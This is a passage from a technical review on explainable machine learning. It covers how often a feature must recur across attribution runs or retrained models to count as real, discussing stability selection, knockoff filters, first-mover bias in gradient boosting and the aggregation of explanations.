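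An edge that survives all seven configurations is not an artifact of any single one. Intermediate frequencies are harder to interpret because researchers don't draw settings at random from a population. Four of the seven configurations used the same scoring method, so an edge that only this method finds could have a frequency of 4/7 (0.57) and pass a majority vote. Adding more variants of another method would lower that frequency without providing new information about the edge.

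Before attributing a change in the explanation to a setting, the analyst should also check how much the explanation varies when only the seed changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bins and measured the effect on LIME. The explanation changed in all six conditions, but only two of the changes were larger than the variation from rerunning LIME.

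Switching the attribution method changes explanations even more. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A feature that every method selects is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm, but a feature that only some select may still be genuine, because the methods define "absent" differently and measure against different baselines. One such feature is x₂ in the earlier min(x₁, x₂) example.

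Agreement between related methods is also weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated ones. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT, which passes scores back through a network, converges to integrated gradients when changes to the input are small. Counting the two as separate votes partly counts the same method twice.

### Explaining one model or many

*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes model auditing, which concerns one trained model, from scientific inquiry, which concerns the process that generated the data. Rerunning the explanation method on a fixed model is suited to auditing, while explaining many retrained models can help with scientific inquiry or with learning what a training procedure tends to produce.

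If a bank refuses someone a loan, that applicant needs an audit of the one model that made the decision. Suppose that model always relies on the applicant's postcode, but only 30% of retrained models do. The postcode then has a frequency of 1 across reruns of the explainer and 0.3 across retrained models. These frequencies should stay separate, because pooling equal numbers of runs from each source would give 0.65, which passes a threshold of 0.6 but describes neither the bank's model nor the training procedure.

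Retraining exposes arbitrary choices in which features a model learns to use. Each model depends on the features it learned, so these differences are not artefacts of the search for explanations. Bykov and colleagues used dropout to sample many versions of a network, then clustered their explanations of a single photograph of trousers into seven groups, which they interpret as different prediction strategies. A high threshold keeps only the features that nearly all the strategies share. Some tasks give models less choice of features. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), a single word determined the label, and language models from different training runs gave almost identical explanations. Shuffling the words in the training sentences lowered the agreement slightly.

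Resampling the training data has limits too. Marx and colleagues generated data in which the outcome depended on only one of three features, and a second was highly correlated with that one. They refitted a linear model to 100 subsamples, and the models consistently underestimated the importance of the true cause. All the subsamples came from one dataset, so most of them shared any chance pattern in it.

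### First-mover bias

Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, builds a model from a sequence of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied what happens when several features carry nearly the same information. An early tree has to pick one of them, often because of a tiny numerical difference. They argue that this pick changes the remaining errors in a way that makes later trees more likely to pick the same feature. Over thousands of trees, SHAP importance builds up on a feature that was first picked by chance, while the predictions hardly depend on which feature it was.

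Their algebraic illustration is weaker than it first appears. It takes two features, A and B, with correlation r, and a target equal to A plus noise. Each step fits a line to one feature and adds a fraction η of the fit to the model. After one step on A, the gain from using each feature next is

gain(A) = (1 − η)² and gain(B) = r²(1 − η)².

A therefore leads by a factor of 1/r², or about 1.23 when r = 0.9. But A had the same lead before the first step, because the target depends on A alone. The paper acknowledges that when the target depends equally on A and B, this kind of boosting alternates between them and no concentration builds up. It attributes the concentration in real trees to threshold splits, tree depth and the random choice of features available to each tree.

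The experiments are more persuasive. Caraker and colleagues simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the leading feature's share of its group's importance rose steadily. When they divided the same total number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the results, the share stayed flat.

They also measured how well importance rankings agreed across 50 repetitions, each with new data. Their own method, DASH, trains 200 models with random settings, drops those that predict poorly, selects up to 30 that use the features differently from one another, and averages their SHAP values. The table gives the mean rank correlation between repetitions.

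| Models explained | Features uncorrelated | Correlation 0.9 within groups |
|---|---|---|
| One large model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 |
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Average of 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 |

The large model is a control for tree count. It has as many trees as all the DASH models together and the same limits on the features available to each tree, so tree count alone cannot explain the stability of DASH. Simple seed averaging did as well as DASH, which suggests that independent training matters more than the way DASH selects its models. The control is imperfect because the large model predicted less accurately than DASH and already trailed it by 0.018 when the features were uncorrelated. Correlated features can therefore explain only about half of the 0.039 gap at a correlation of 0.9.

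The gains in stability on real data ranged from very large to negligible. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, where 21 pairs had correlations above 0.9, stability was 0.376 for the best tuned model, 0.862 for seed averaging and 0.925 for DASH. Every repetition used the same data, so the improvement came entirely from reducing the effect of model choice. On California house prices, where the correlations are milder, DASH raised stability from 0.969 to 0.978, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the simulations, DASH took 3.2 times as long as the standard workflow, and seed averaging took 5.4 times as long.

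DASH averages scores, so five interchangeable features share the credit. If the analyst instead counts selections, and each run selects only the top-scoring feature of the five, each feature has a frequency near 0.2 across independently trained models, so a majority threshold drops them all. If the analyst only reruns the explainer on one model, the feature that happened to score highest in that model can have a frequency of 1.

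Independent training does not remove every misleading feature. In another simulation, the outcome depended on one feature, and a second feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first but no effect of its own. The second feature received 6.8% of the importance from the best single model, 7.4% from seed averaging and 8.9% from DASH. All the models learned from data with this correlation, and some of them used it.

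### How much variation comes from each source

An analyst can learn which source of variation matters most by changing one while holding the others fixed. Caraker and colleagues crossed seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds and measured how much of the variance in importance scores came from each source. For the best single model, the model seed accounted for 40.6% and the data for 37.6%, with the rest due to interaction and noise. For DASH, the model seed's share fell to 16.2% and the data's rose to 73.6%. Someone who kept retraining on the same dataset would therefore miss most of the remaining variation.

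Hwang and colleagues measured disagreement between explanations from two sources, the model and the explainer. They retrained the model five times with the explainer's settings fixed, then ran SHAP with five different backgrounds on one fixed model. On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, retraining generally caused more disagreement, although this varied with the type of model. On two datasets of about 45,000 rows, changing the background caused more. A likely reason is that a wider range of models can fit a small training set.

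These are two separate comparisons, so we cannot tell from them whether some models are harder to explain consistently than others. The explainer's seed also did not control all of its randomness. When SHAP used every training row as background on the 988-row dataset, the top three features for the neural networks still differed between pairs of runs in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons. The 16 features have 65,536 possible combinations, and each run was limited to trying 1,024.

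### The effective number of runs

A hundred runs provide less information than the number suggests if they tend to make the same choices. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs in whether they select a given feature. If every pair of runs has the same correlation, the variance of the selection frequency is

Var(s) = p(1 − p)/M × [1 + (M − 1)ρ],

where p is the probability that a run selects the feature. With independent runs, the variance would be p(1 − p)/M. The M correlated runs are therefore worth

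M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 100 runs are worth about 9. A thousand runs are worth 9.9, and no number of runs is worth more than 1/ρ = 10. For a feature that half of all runs would select, the standard error of the frequency is 0.05 with 100 independent runs and about 0.17 with these correlated ones.

The correlation ρ between runs depends on the question. Reruns of an explainer with fresh seeds are independent if the analyst is asking about one fixed model, but correlated if the question is about the training procedure, because they all use the same trained model. Suppose two runs on the same model have a correlation of 0.5, and runs on different models have none. A hundred runs on one model are then equivalent to about 2 independent runs, ten runs on each of ten models to about 18, and one run on each of 100 models to the full 100.

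To estimate ρ, the analyst can explain several models several times each and record how often two runs on the same model both select the feature. If that share is b, then

ρ = (b − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

For example, if half of all runs select the feature and 30% of same-model pairs both do, ρ is 0.2.

A shared dataset is harder to correct for. Two random subsamples that each contain 90% of the rows share about 90% of their rows, while two random halves share about half. Smaller subsamples make the runs less alike, but they also give each model less data to learn from. The estimate of ρ above also misses any influence the dataset has on all the models equally, because that influence changes p itself and can be detected only with new data.

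## How often must a feature recur to be kept?

A threshold should be high enough that artefacts rarely reach it by chance. How high that is depends on how the artefacts get into the sampled explanations.

### Random and favoured artefacts

Suppose there are 1,000 features and each run of the attribution method returns 50 of them. In the simplest null model, an artefact enters each run at random, independently of the other runs, with probability 50/1,000 = 0.05. The number of runs that contain it then follows a binomial distribution. Its chance of appearing in at least 10 of 20 runs is

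Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, summing over k from 10 to 20,

or about 1 in 90 million. A much lower threshold would also work. Even if all 1,000 features were artefacts of this kind, only about 0.03 of them on average would appear in 7 or more of the 20 runs.

The result changes if the search favours an artefact. An artefact that enters each run with probability 0.5 has a 59% chance of appearing in at least 10 of 20 runs. With 100 runs, its chance of reaching τ = 0.5 is still 54%. Raising τ to 0.7 cuts the chance to 6% for 20 runs, but an artefact that enters 95% of runs would still pass almost every time. The threshold therefore reliably excludes only artefacts that enter at random.

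### Stability selection

Statisticians have studied a version of this filter since Meinshausen and Bühlmann (*Stability Selection*, 2008) proposed running a feature-selection method on many random halves of a dataset. Their main example is the lasso, whose penalty determines how many features it selects. They run the lasso on about 100 random halves over a range of penalties. At each penalty, they compute the fraction of halves in which a feature is selected, and they keep the feature if its highest fraction is at least a threshold τ.

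Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes as the features and vitamin B2 production as the outcome. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes were known to be irrelevant. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. At least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly when genes were compared by how often they were selected. When the researchers also varied the penalty on each gene at random, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

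They also proved a bound on V, the number of irrelevant features that the filter keeps:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1)p).

Here q is the average number of features that a run selects over the whole range of penalties, p is the total number of features, and τ must be above 0.5. If p = 1,000 and τ = 0.7, then (2τ − 1)p = 400. The bound is 20²/400 = 1 falsely kept feature if each run selects 20 features, and 50²/400 = 6.25 if each run selects 50. Selecting fewer features per run lowers the bound more than raising the threshold does. With q = 50, even τ = 1 only lowers it to 2.5.

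*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) gives a short proof for a variant that repeatedly splits the data into two halves and runs the search on both. Let *a* be the probability that a run on half the data selects a given feature.

1. The two halves share no data points, so the probability that both runs select the feature is a².
2. If both runs select the feature in a share d of the pairs, its frequency over all runs is at most (1 + d)/2. To reach τ, it needs d of at least 2τ − 1.
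3. The average value of d is a². By Markov's inequality, the probability that d reaches 2τ − 1 is at most a²/(2τ − 1).
4. If a is no more than q/p for every irrelevant feature, adding up over at most p features gives q²/((2τ − 1)p).

With a = 0.05 and τ = 0.7, each feature's chance of passing is at most 0.0025/0.4 = 0.00625. The binomial model gives a far smaller chance because it assumes independent runs. Runs on random halves of one dataset are not independent, and the bound allows for the worst case.

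### Assumptions that attribution runs break

The bound needs independent data points and runs on random halves of them. It also makes two assumptions about the search:

- The search treats all irrelevant features alike, so exchanging any two of them would not change how likely it is to select them. Statisticians call this exchangeability.
- The search is no worse than random guessing, meaning that the ratio of relevant to irrelevant features in its selections is at least as high as in the full list.

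Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the assumption about guessing "quite harmless", and most attribution methods should satisfy it. They concede that exchangeability is "perhaps stronger than one would wish", although the bound held up well in their tests on real data. Attribution runs usually violate exchangeability. For instance, Carter and colleagues' border pixels were selected far more often than the average rate of q/p.

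Correlated features also break exchangeability. In *2D Stability Selection*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026) simulated 100 observations of 1,000 features, five of which affected the outcome. Ten irrelevant features were correlated with those five. The lasso selected these ten in 47% of the random halves on average, compared with 56% for the four relevant features with weak effects, so no threshold could reliably separate the two groups. The bound does not apply to the ten, because resampling the observations leaves the correlations in place. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's test could not detect this problem, because shuffling broke any link between the shuffled genes and the six unshuffled ones.

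To address this, Nouraie and colleagues add random noise to the feature values before each run. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average selection frequency of the ten irrelevant features fell to 9%. The weak relevant features stayed at 54% to 62% for noise up to 0.4. On average, the noise acts like a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients and changes which correlated features the lasso tends to select. Adding that penalty directly, without noise, worked just as well in their simulations. Adding noise can also make selection worse, depending on how the features are correlated.

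Many attribution runs don't use half-samples. Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard (2014), in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates*, extended the theory to subsamples of any size, but rerunning SHAP or LIME with a new seed involves no subsampling of this kind. For independent seeds on a fixed model, the analyst can use the binomial calculation instead. That calculation still requires an estimate of how often an artefact is selected, and q/p is a safe estimate only if the search doesn't favour some artefacts over others.

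### Tighter bounds

Shah and Samworth's version drops both exchangeability and the assumption about random guessing, but it limits only how many rarely selected features pass the filter, whether or not they are relevant. If each run selects 50 of 1,000 features, the average selection probability is 0.05. A single run on half the data will select some features whose probability is 0.05 or lower. At τ = 0.6, the filter keeps at most a quarter as many such features on average. The guarantee does not cover a favoured artefact with a selection probability of 0.5, because that is above 0.05.

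For thresholds τ below 0.5, there is also a bound on the opposite error, which is dropping a feature that is usually selected. A feature with selection probability a fails to reach τ with probability at most (1 − a)²/(1 − 2τ). For a = 0.9 and τ = 0.3, this bound is 0.01/0.4, or 2.5%.

They also tightened the bound on rarely selected features by making assumptions about the distribution of d. With p = 1,000, q = 50, τ = 0.7 and 50 pairs of halves, the basic bound is 6.25. It falls to about 3.2 if the distribution has a single peak, and to about 0.97 under a stronger condition on its shape, which they chose because it matched their simulations.

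A tighter bound lets the analyst use a lower threshold for the same limit on errors. Shah and Samworth tested this on 62 samples of colon tissue, some cancerous and some normal, with 1,908 genes as features. They allowed an average of 0.5 rarely selected genes through the filter. With q = 8, they kept 1.1 genes on average under the original bound, and a classifier using those genes misclassified 21.7% of the test samples. Under their tightest bound, they kept 5.1 genes on average, and the error rate fell to 15.8%.

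Melikechi and Miller (2024) argue in *Integrated path stability selection* that even these bounds are too cautious. They simulated datasets with 20 relevant features out of 1,000. Existing versions of stability selection usually kept no irrelevant features but found few of the relevant ones. A cross-validated lasso found about 14 of the 20, along with more than 50 irrelevant features.

Their alternative averages a feature's scores over the whole range of penalties instead of using its highest frequency. At each penalty, a frequency s scores (2s − 1)² or (2s − 1)³, or zero if s is below 0.5. A feature therefore scores well by recurring at many penalties. When the number of runs is large, the main term of the error bound changes from q²/p to q⁴/p³ for the squared version, or q⁶/p⁵ for the cubed one. For q = 50 and p = 1,000, these terms are 2.5, 0.006 and 0.00002. They are not directly comparable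 as error counts, because each bound also involves a threshold and the new score has a different scale.

In a simulation with 15 relevant features out of 200 and a target of one false feature, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's original method kept two relevant features and no irrelevant ones. Melikechi and Miller's cubed version kept eight relevant and one irrelevant. Their theorem still requires that no irrelevant feature has an above-average selection probability. When that holds, their method finds more relevant features in the same data, but it gives no guarantee against an artefact that the search selects more often than average.

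### The sampling error of a frequency

The number of runs limits how precisely the analyst knows each selection frequency. If the runs are independent, the standard error of s is

√(s(1 − s)/M).

At s = 0.7, the standard error is 0.10 for 20 runs and 0.05 for 100. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 525 runs. If the runs are correlated, M is the effective number of runs.

With τ = 0.7 and 20 runs, a feature whose true selection probability is 0.6 has a 25% chance of passing, and one with probability 0.8 has a 9% chance of failing. With 100 runs, these error rates fall to about 2.5% and 0.6%. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found 100 subsamples sufficient in practice, and *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) also reports that this number gives accurate frequencies in most situations. A feature whose true probability equals τ will pass about half the time, however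 many runs are used.

The formula fails when a feature appears in every run or in none. It gives a standard error of zero for a feature that appears in all 20 runs, but a feature with a true selection probability of 0.86 would appear in all 20 about 5% of the time. With 100 runs, the corresponding selection probability is 0.97.

### Calibration with planted fakes

An analyst can also set the threshold by adding fake features to the data and seeing how often the search selects them. Boruta, a feature-selection method built on random forests, uses shuffled copies of the real features, called shadow features. Shuffling a column across the examples preserves its values but breaks its link to the outcome. Boruta trains a forest on the real and shadow features together and gives a real feature a "hit" if it is more important than the most important shadow feature. It repeats this with fresh shuffles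 and compares each real feature's hit count with the number expected from fair coin tosses.

If each of 20 rounds were a coin toss, a feature would get 15 or more hits about 2% of the time and 14 or more about 6% of the time. A single feature tested at the 5% level therefore needs at least 15 hits, or 75% of the rounds. Testing many features at once requires a stricter threshold. Shuffling breaks a feature's correlations with the other features, so an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one can beat every shadow in every round.

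Knockoffs are fake features that preserve these correlations. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar generated a knockoff for each of the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features. The knockoffs approximately preserve the originals' correlations but contain no additional information about the labels.

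A classifier then predicted the labels from originals and knockoffs together. Each feature's score W is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features score t or more. Enkhbayar chose the lowest t for which

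(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

This gave t = 0.158 and kept 129 features, which means that no more than 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee is that the share of false discoveries would average at most 10% over many repetitions, not that at most 10% of these particular 129 features are false, as Enkhbayar suggests. It also depends on a Gaussian approximation to the features' distribution, which is a rough fit for activations that are often exactly zero. A feature counts as "real" in this test if it helps predict the label of a review. The test does not show that Pythia's output depends on the feature; showing that would require an intervention.

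Enkhbayar used a single random seed, and new knockoffs could lead to a different selection. The analyst can repeat the procedure with fresh knockoffs and form a consensus set of the features selected in at least a share τ of the runs. If each run selects v false features on average, the expected number of false features in the consensus set is at most v/τ, because each one adds at least τ to the average number of false features per run. With v = 2 and τ = 0.5, the limit is four. This limit holds even if the runs are strongly correlated, but the analyst needs a reliable value for v.

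*Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl* (Hédou, Marić and colleagues, 2024) uses fake features to set the threshold τ. The method, Stabl, adds knockoffs or shuffled features to a medical dataset, runs a search such as the lasso on many subsamples, and records how often the search selects each real and fake feature. For each possible threshold, Stabl uses the number of fakes that pass to estimate what share of the passing real features are false. It then picks the threshold with the lowest estimate.

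For example, suppose there are as many fakes as real features and the estimate has the same form as Enkhbayar's, with 1 added to the number of fakes.

| Threshold τ | Real features that pass | Fakes that pass | Estimated share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30 | 5 | 6/30 = 20% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 1/8 = 12.5% |

The best threshold is 0.6. Going higher removes real features without removing any more fakes.

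In Hédou and colleagues' simulations, the estimate at the chosen threshold was consistently higher than the true share of false features, so it was conservative. The estimate worked better with more fake features, especially above 500. The chosen threshold varied greatly with the number of samples, which is a good reason not to fix τ in advance.

Nouraie and colleagues use a simpler rule that needs no fakes. They sort the features by frequency, find the largest gap between neighbours, and put τ in the middle of it. If the frequencies are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.35, then τ is 0.625. There is always a largest gap, so the rule keeps some features even when every feature is an artefact. Their bound on false features does not cover this rule.

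A fixed model has no inputs for fake features, but the analyst can put it in a wrapper that accepts the extra inputs and ignores them. Any fake in a sampled explanation must then be a search artefact, like x₄ in the earlier example. The fakes are a fair guide only to artefacts that arise in the same way. If the search favours pixels at the border and the fakes are elsewhere, the fakes will recur less often than the border artefacts, and the threshold will be too low.

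### Unanimity

At τ = 1, a feature is kept only if it appears in every run, so its chance of being kept depends on the number of runs, M. A feature with a selection probability of 0.95 has a 60% chance of being kept after 10 runs, 36% after 20 and 0.6% after 100. Even with a selection probability of 0.99, the chance after 100 runs is only 37%. The consensus set can only shrink as M grows, and in the long run it contains only the features that appear in every possible run.

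Bolasso, an earlier method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann discuss, keeps only the features selected in every resampled dataset. It finds the right features as the amount of data grows without limit, provided the total number of features stays fixed and the penalty shrinks at a particular rate. If the penalty is too large, Bolasso may keep irrelevant features even with this rule.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) replace sampling with optimisation in *Partial Order in Chaos*, so unanimity no longer depends on M. They consider every model of a given type whose average error on the data is at most ε, and keep only statements that are true of all of them. These statements are about the sign of a feature's attribution or which of two features matters more. To check that a feature always raises a prediction, they find its lowest attribution in any of the models and test whether it is above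 zero.

For linear models and some more flexible ones, the calculation is exact. The equally good models form an ellipsoid around the best model, and a feature's attribution is a weighted sum of the model's coefficients. Its lowest and highest values are

(attribution in the best model) ± c√(ε − ε₀),

where ε₀ is the best model's error and c depends on the data and the feature. Allowing four times as much extra error doubles the width of the range. For random forests, the optimisation covers only some of the equally good models, so a forest outside that group could still disagree.

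The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves two features unranked relative to each other when their order differs between models. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated task in which x₁ and x₂ play identical roles. They trained five neural networks with similar accuracy and explained one prediction for which x₁ and x₂ had the same value. x₂ ranked above x₁ in four of the explanations and below it in the fifth, which came from the second most accurate network. The statement "x₂ matters more than x₁" therefore has a frequency of 0.8 and would pass a threshold of 0.7, even though it is false of the process that generated the data. The partial order leaves x₁ and x₂ unranked relative to each other and places both above x₃, because they ranked above x₃ in all five explanations.

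They also fitted models to COMPAS scores, which US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They asked why a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences had a higher score than a 54-year-old white man with three. In the best model, both age and race helped to explain the gap. Across all models whose regularised error was within 2% of the best, age always raised the younger man's score and was always the most important feature, but the attribution for race was positive in some models and negative in others, so race was left out of the consensus. This shows only that a model can fit the scores about equally well without race raising the younger man's score. Race may still have raised his score in COMPAS itself, a proprietary system that Laberge and colleagues could not examine directly.

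The analyst now has to choose the error tolerance ε instead of M and τ. A very small tolerance admits few models besides the best one, while a large one admits so many that they agree on almost nothing. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of possible statements that are kept at each ε and look for a value beyond which small changes in ε have little effect. For models of house prices, they allowed errors up to 200 above the best model's. The models still disagreed about whether having no garage lowered the predicted price of the cheapest house, so Laberge and colleagues left that feature out.

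### Comparing the usual thresholds

The table compares four common thresholds. The bound is Meinshausen and Bühlmann's for p = 1,000 and q = 20. The other columns give the chance that a feature passes each threshold, assuming independent runs. The artefact, which the search is biased towards, has a selection probability of 0.5, and the genuine feature has one of 0.8.

| τ | Bound on false features | Artefact, 20 runs | Genuine feature, 20 runs | Genuine feature, 100 runs |
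|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 6% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0001% | 1% | Almost 0% |

A threshold of 0.5 has some support from Bayesian statistics, where keeping every variable with at least a 50% probability of belonging in the model is optimal for certain kinds of prediction. But a selection frequency measures how often a search returns a variable, not the probability that the variable belongs in the model, so an artefact that the search favours can reach 0.5 as easily as a genuine feature can.

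Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 and report that results vary little within that range. Melikechi and Miller cite several later studies that found the choice does matter, even within that range. Part of the disagreement may arise because Meinshausen and Bühlmann, when they change the threshold, also adjust the number of features selected per run to keep the error bound fixed. This adjustment offsets some of the threshold's effect.

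Hédou and colleagues found that the best fixed threshold depended on the amount of data. In their simulations, 0.3 worked best with fewer than 75 samples and 0.8 with more than 500. On a real COVID-19 severity dataset, a threshold of 0.3 gave a model with an AUC of 0.85, while 0.5 removed every feature and left predictions no better than chance. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) also notes that in difficult problems even relevant features can have selection probabilities below 0.5.

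Without planted fakes or other evidence about the search, 0.7 is a reasonable starting point. Raising the threshold to 0.9 only halves the bound, but it removes most features with a selection probability of 0.8, and does so more reliably with more runs. A threshold of 0.9 suits cases where a false feature would be harmful and genuine ones recur in nearly every run. A threshold of 0.5 or lower makes more sense when missing a feature would be worse than keeping a false one, as in screening for candidates to test by intervention. With 20 runs, features at 0.70 and 0.65 differ by a single run. Whatever the threshold, publishing the frequencies alongside the consensus set lets readers see which features only just passed or failed.

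## Does recurrence recover features known to be real, and does it beat averaging?

Error bounds limit how many artefacts pass a threshold only if their assumptions hold. A more direct check is to generate data from a known formula, train models on it, and see whether the features that survive the filter are the ones in the formula. Because this check compares explanations with the data rather than the model, it can count a correct explanation as wrong. If a badly trained model ignores a feature in the formula, an accurate explanation of that model would leave the feature out too.

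An analyst with many explanations can count how often each feature recurs, average the scores, or merge the models into one and explain that model.

Counting is a kind of averaging, because a selection frequency is the mean of a score that equals 1 when a run returns the feature and 0 when it doesn't. The count discards the size of each run's original score, so one run with an enormous score can't get a feature past the filter on its own. But the count also treats a feature that barely makes a run's list the same as one that scores far above the rest.

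### Counting top-ranked features

*Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez, 2023) compared the two rules directly on four generated datasets. Each had 1,500 to 2,500 rows and 20 to 75 features. The features were random numbers between 0 and 1, and only three or four of them determined the outcome. In one dataset the outcome was F19⁴ − F21³ + F24² − F26, and the other 26 features were noise.

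The researchers trained five types of model 50 times on each dataset and kept the most accurate of each type, which left 20 models. They explained each model with six attribution methods, including LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, and combined the results in several ways. One of these, a counting rule, took the top N features from each explanation and ranked them by how often they appeared.

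The plain average of the scores was almost perfect on all four datasets. Counting did better than the harmonic mean, the geometric mean and the average rank, which found the real features in only 2 of the 20 cases. Even so, Banegas-Luna and colleagues judged counting too unreliable to use. They chart the top five features but give no overall score, so it is hard to say how large the gap is.

They blame noise features that regularly rank just below the real ones and so collect votes. A fixed-length list makes this unavoidable. If the list has five places and only three features are real, every explanation must give votes to at least two noise features. Averaging gives those features little weight because their scores are small.

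Their own rule did slightly better than the plain average. It rescales each method's scores to the range 0 to 1 and multiplies them by (2A − 1)², where A is the model's AUC. A model with an AUC of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.81, and a model with an AUC of 0.6 gets 0.04. For methods that explain single predictions, a similar factor gives more weight to confident predictions.

The rule found all four real features in a poor nearest-neighbour model, where the plain average did not. Banegas-Luna and colleagues credit the accuracy weight, but that can't be the reason. They report results separately for each model, and within one model the weight multiplies every feature's score by the same number, which leaves the features' order unchanged. This case was also a regression, so there were no class probabilities to use as weights. The rescaling is more likely the cause, because without it the attribution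 method with the largest scores dominates the average.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proves that the error of an averaged explanation is never more than the mean error of the explanations being averaged. The paper concludes that averaging does better than using one method alone, but the proof compares the average with a typical method, not with the best one. Suppose the correct scores for two features are (1, 0), and two methods return (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and its error of 0.71 equals the mean of the two methods' errors, 0 and 1.41, but is worse than the better method's. Averaging helps when the errors point in different directions. If the methods had returned (1.2, 0) and (0.8, 0), for example, the average would have been exactly right.

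### Pooling over many models

Banegas-Luna and colleagues varied the attribution method and kept each model fixed. Other tests vary the model.

Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, simulated datasets of 1,000 examples with 500 features, 25 of which affected the outcome. On each dataset they trained neural networks under 300 settings and recorded the importance scores after each of 300 passes through the data, which gave 90,000 versions of the network. They then averaged the scores over 500 good versions and applied a knockoff filter once, allowing an average of 20% false discoveries.

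In the most closely examined simulation, the single network with the lowest validation error recovered an average of 52.7% of the real features across 100 datasets. Averaging the 500 versions with the lowest error raised this to 55.9%, and averaging 500 chosen by a statistical measure that favours unusual sets of scores raised it to 60.0%. In a dataset with 25 real features, these figures amount to about 13, 14 and 15. The best of the 90,000 versions recovered 61.5%, but nobody could have identified it without knowing which features were real.

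The results of averaging depend on which models are included. On a dataset of 7,596 proteins from people with and without Alzheimer's disease, the best single network led to 46 selected proteins, and averages over 100 good versions led to 60 and 61. An average over all 4,000 saved versions, including the bad ones, led to only 8. Gyawali and colleagues treat a longer list as a sign of greater power because the filter limits false discoveries, but nobody knows which proteins in this dataset are truly related to the disease.

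In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) draw a bootstrap version of the dataset and find every sparse decision tree whose error is within a set tolerance of the best. They measure a feature's importance in each tree by how much the error rises when they shuffle that feature's values. They repeat this hundreds of times and combine the results into one distribution of importance for each feature. Every bootstrap dataset gets the same total weight, however many good trees it has.

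That weighting matters because the number of good trees is unstable. Across 500 bootstraps of one dataset with 124 observations, it ranged from ten to more than 10,000. In one bootstrap, the importance of a real feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree relied on it. A rule that keeps only the features used by all equally good models would drop this feature in the first case and keep it in the second.

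Donnelly and colleagues tested their method on four known formulas with 28 features in total, 15 of them real. For each method, they labeled the lowest-ranked features irrelevant, using the known number of irrelevant features as the cutoff. Their method made no mistakes, and neither did four of the alternatives. Three of those used random forests and took the median importance over 500 bootstraps. The fourth used all the good trees from the original dataset, without bootstrapping. Methods that explained one model trained on one dataset generally did poorly. Pooling across models or datasets therefore helped, but this test was too easy to show which kind of pooling is best.

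The size of each feature's importance was harder to recover. Donnelly and colleagues built an interval for each feature from a single training set, then computed each feature's importance to the true formula on 500 new datasets. Their intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. Each of the other methods they compared missed the true value almost every time for at least one feature.

They also applied the method to cells infected with HIV, to find genes that predict how active the virus is. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with an importance above zero in 78.4% of good trees. With 738 bootstraps, this selection frequency is within 0.05 of its long-run value with 95% confidence. The gene would pass a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.8. A rule requiring every good tree to rely on the gene would have kept it in fewer than 4% of the bootstraps. No earlier research had linked LINC00486 to HIV,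 so the gene is a candidate for laboratory work, and the result cannot show which threshold is right.

### A strict rule against an average

Bykov and colleagues came closest to testing a frequency threshold on explanations, in an experiment with handwritten digits on random backgrounds. Their 5th-percentile heatmap serves as the strict rule here and corresponds roughly to τ = 0.95. They also scored the plain average of the 100 heatmaps and, where possible, the heatmap of a single network with average weights. The table shows the share of positive relevance that fell on the digit, which would be 25% for random scores.

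| How the networks were sampled | Strict rule | Average | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from different random starts | 99.99% | 93.6% | Not available |
| Dropout | 98.8% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| Laplace approximation | 78.3% | 85.1% | 84.6% |

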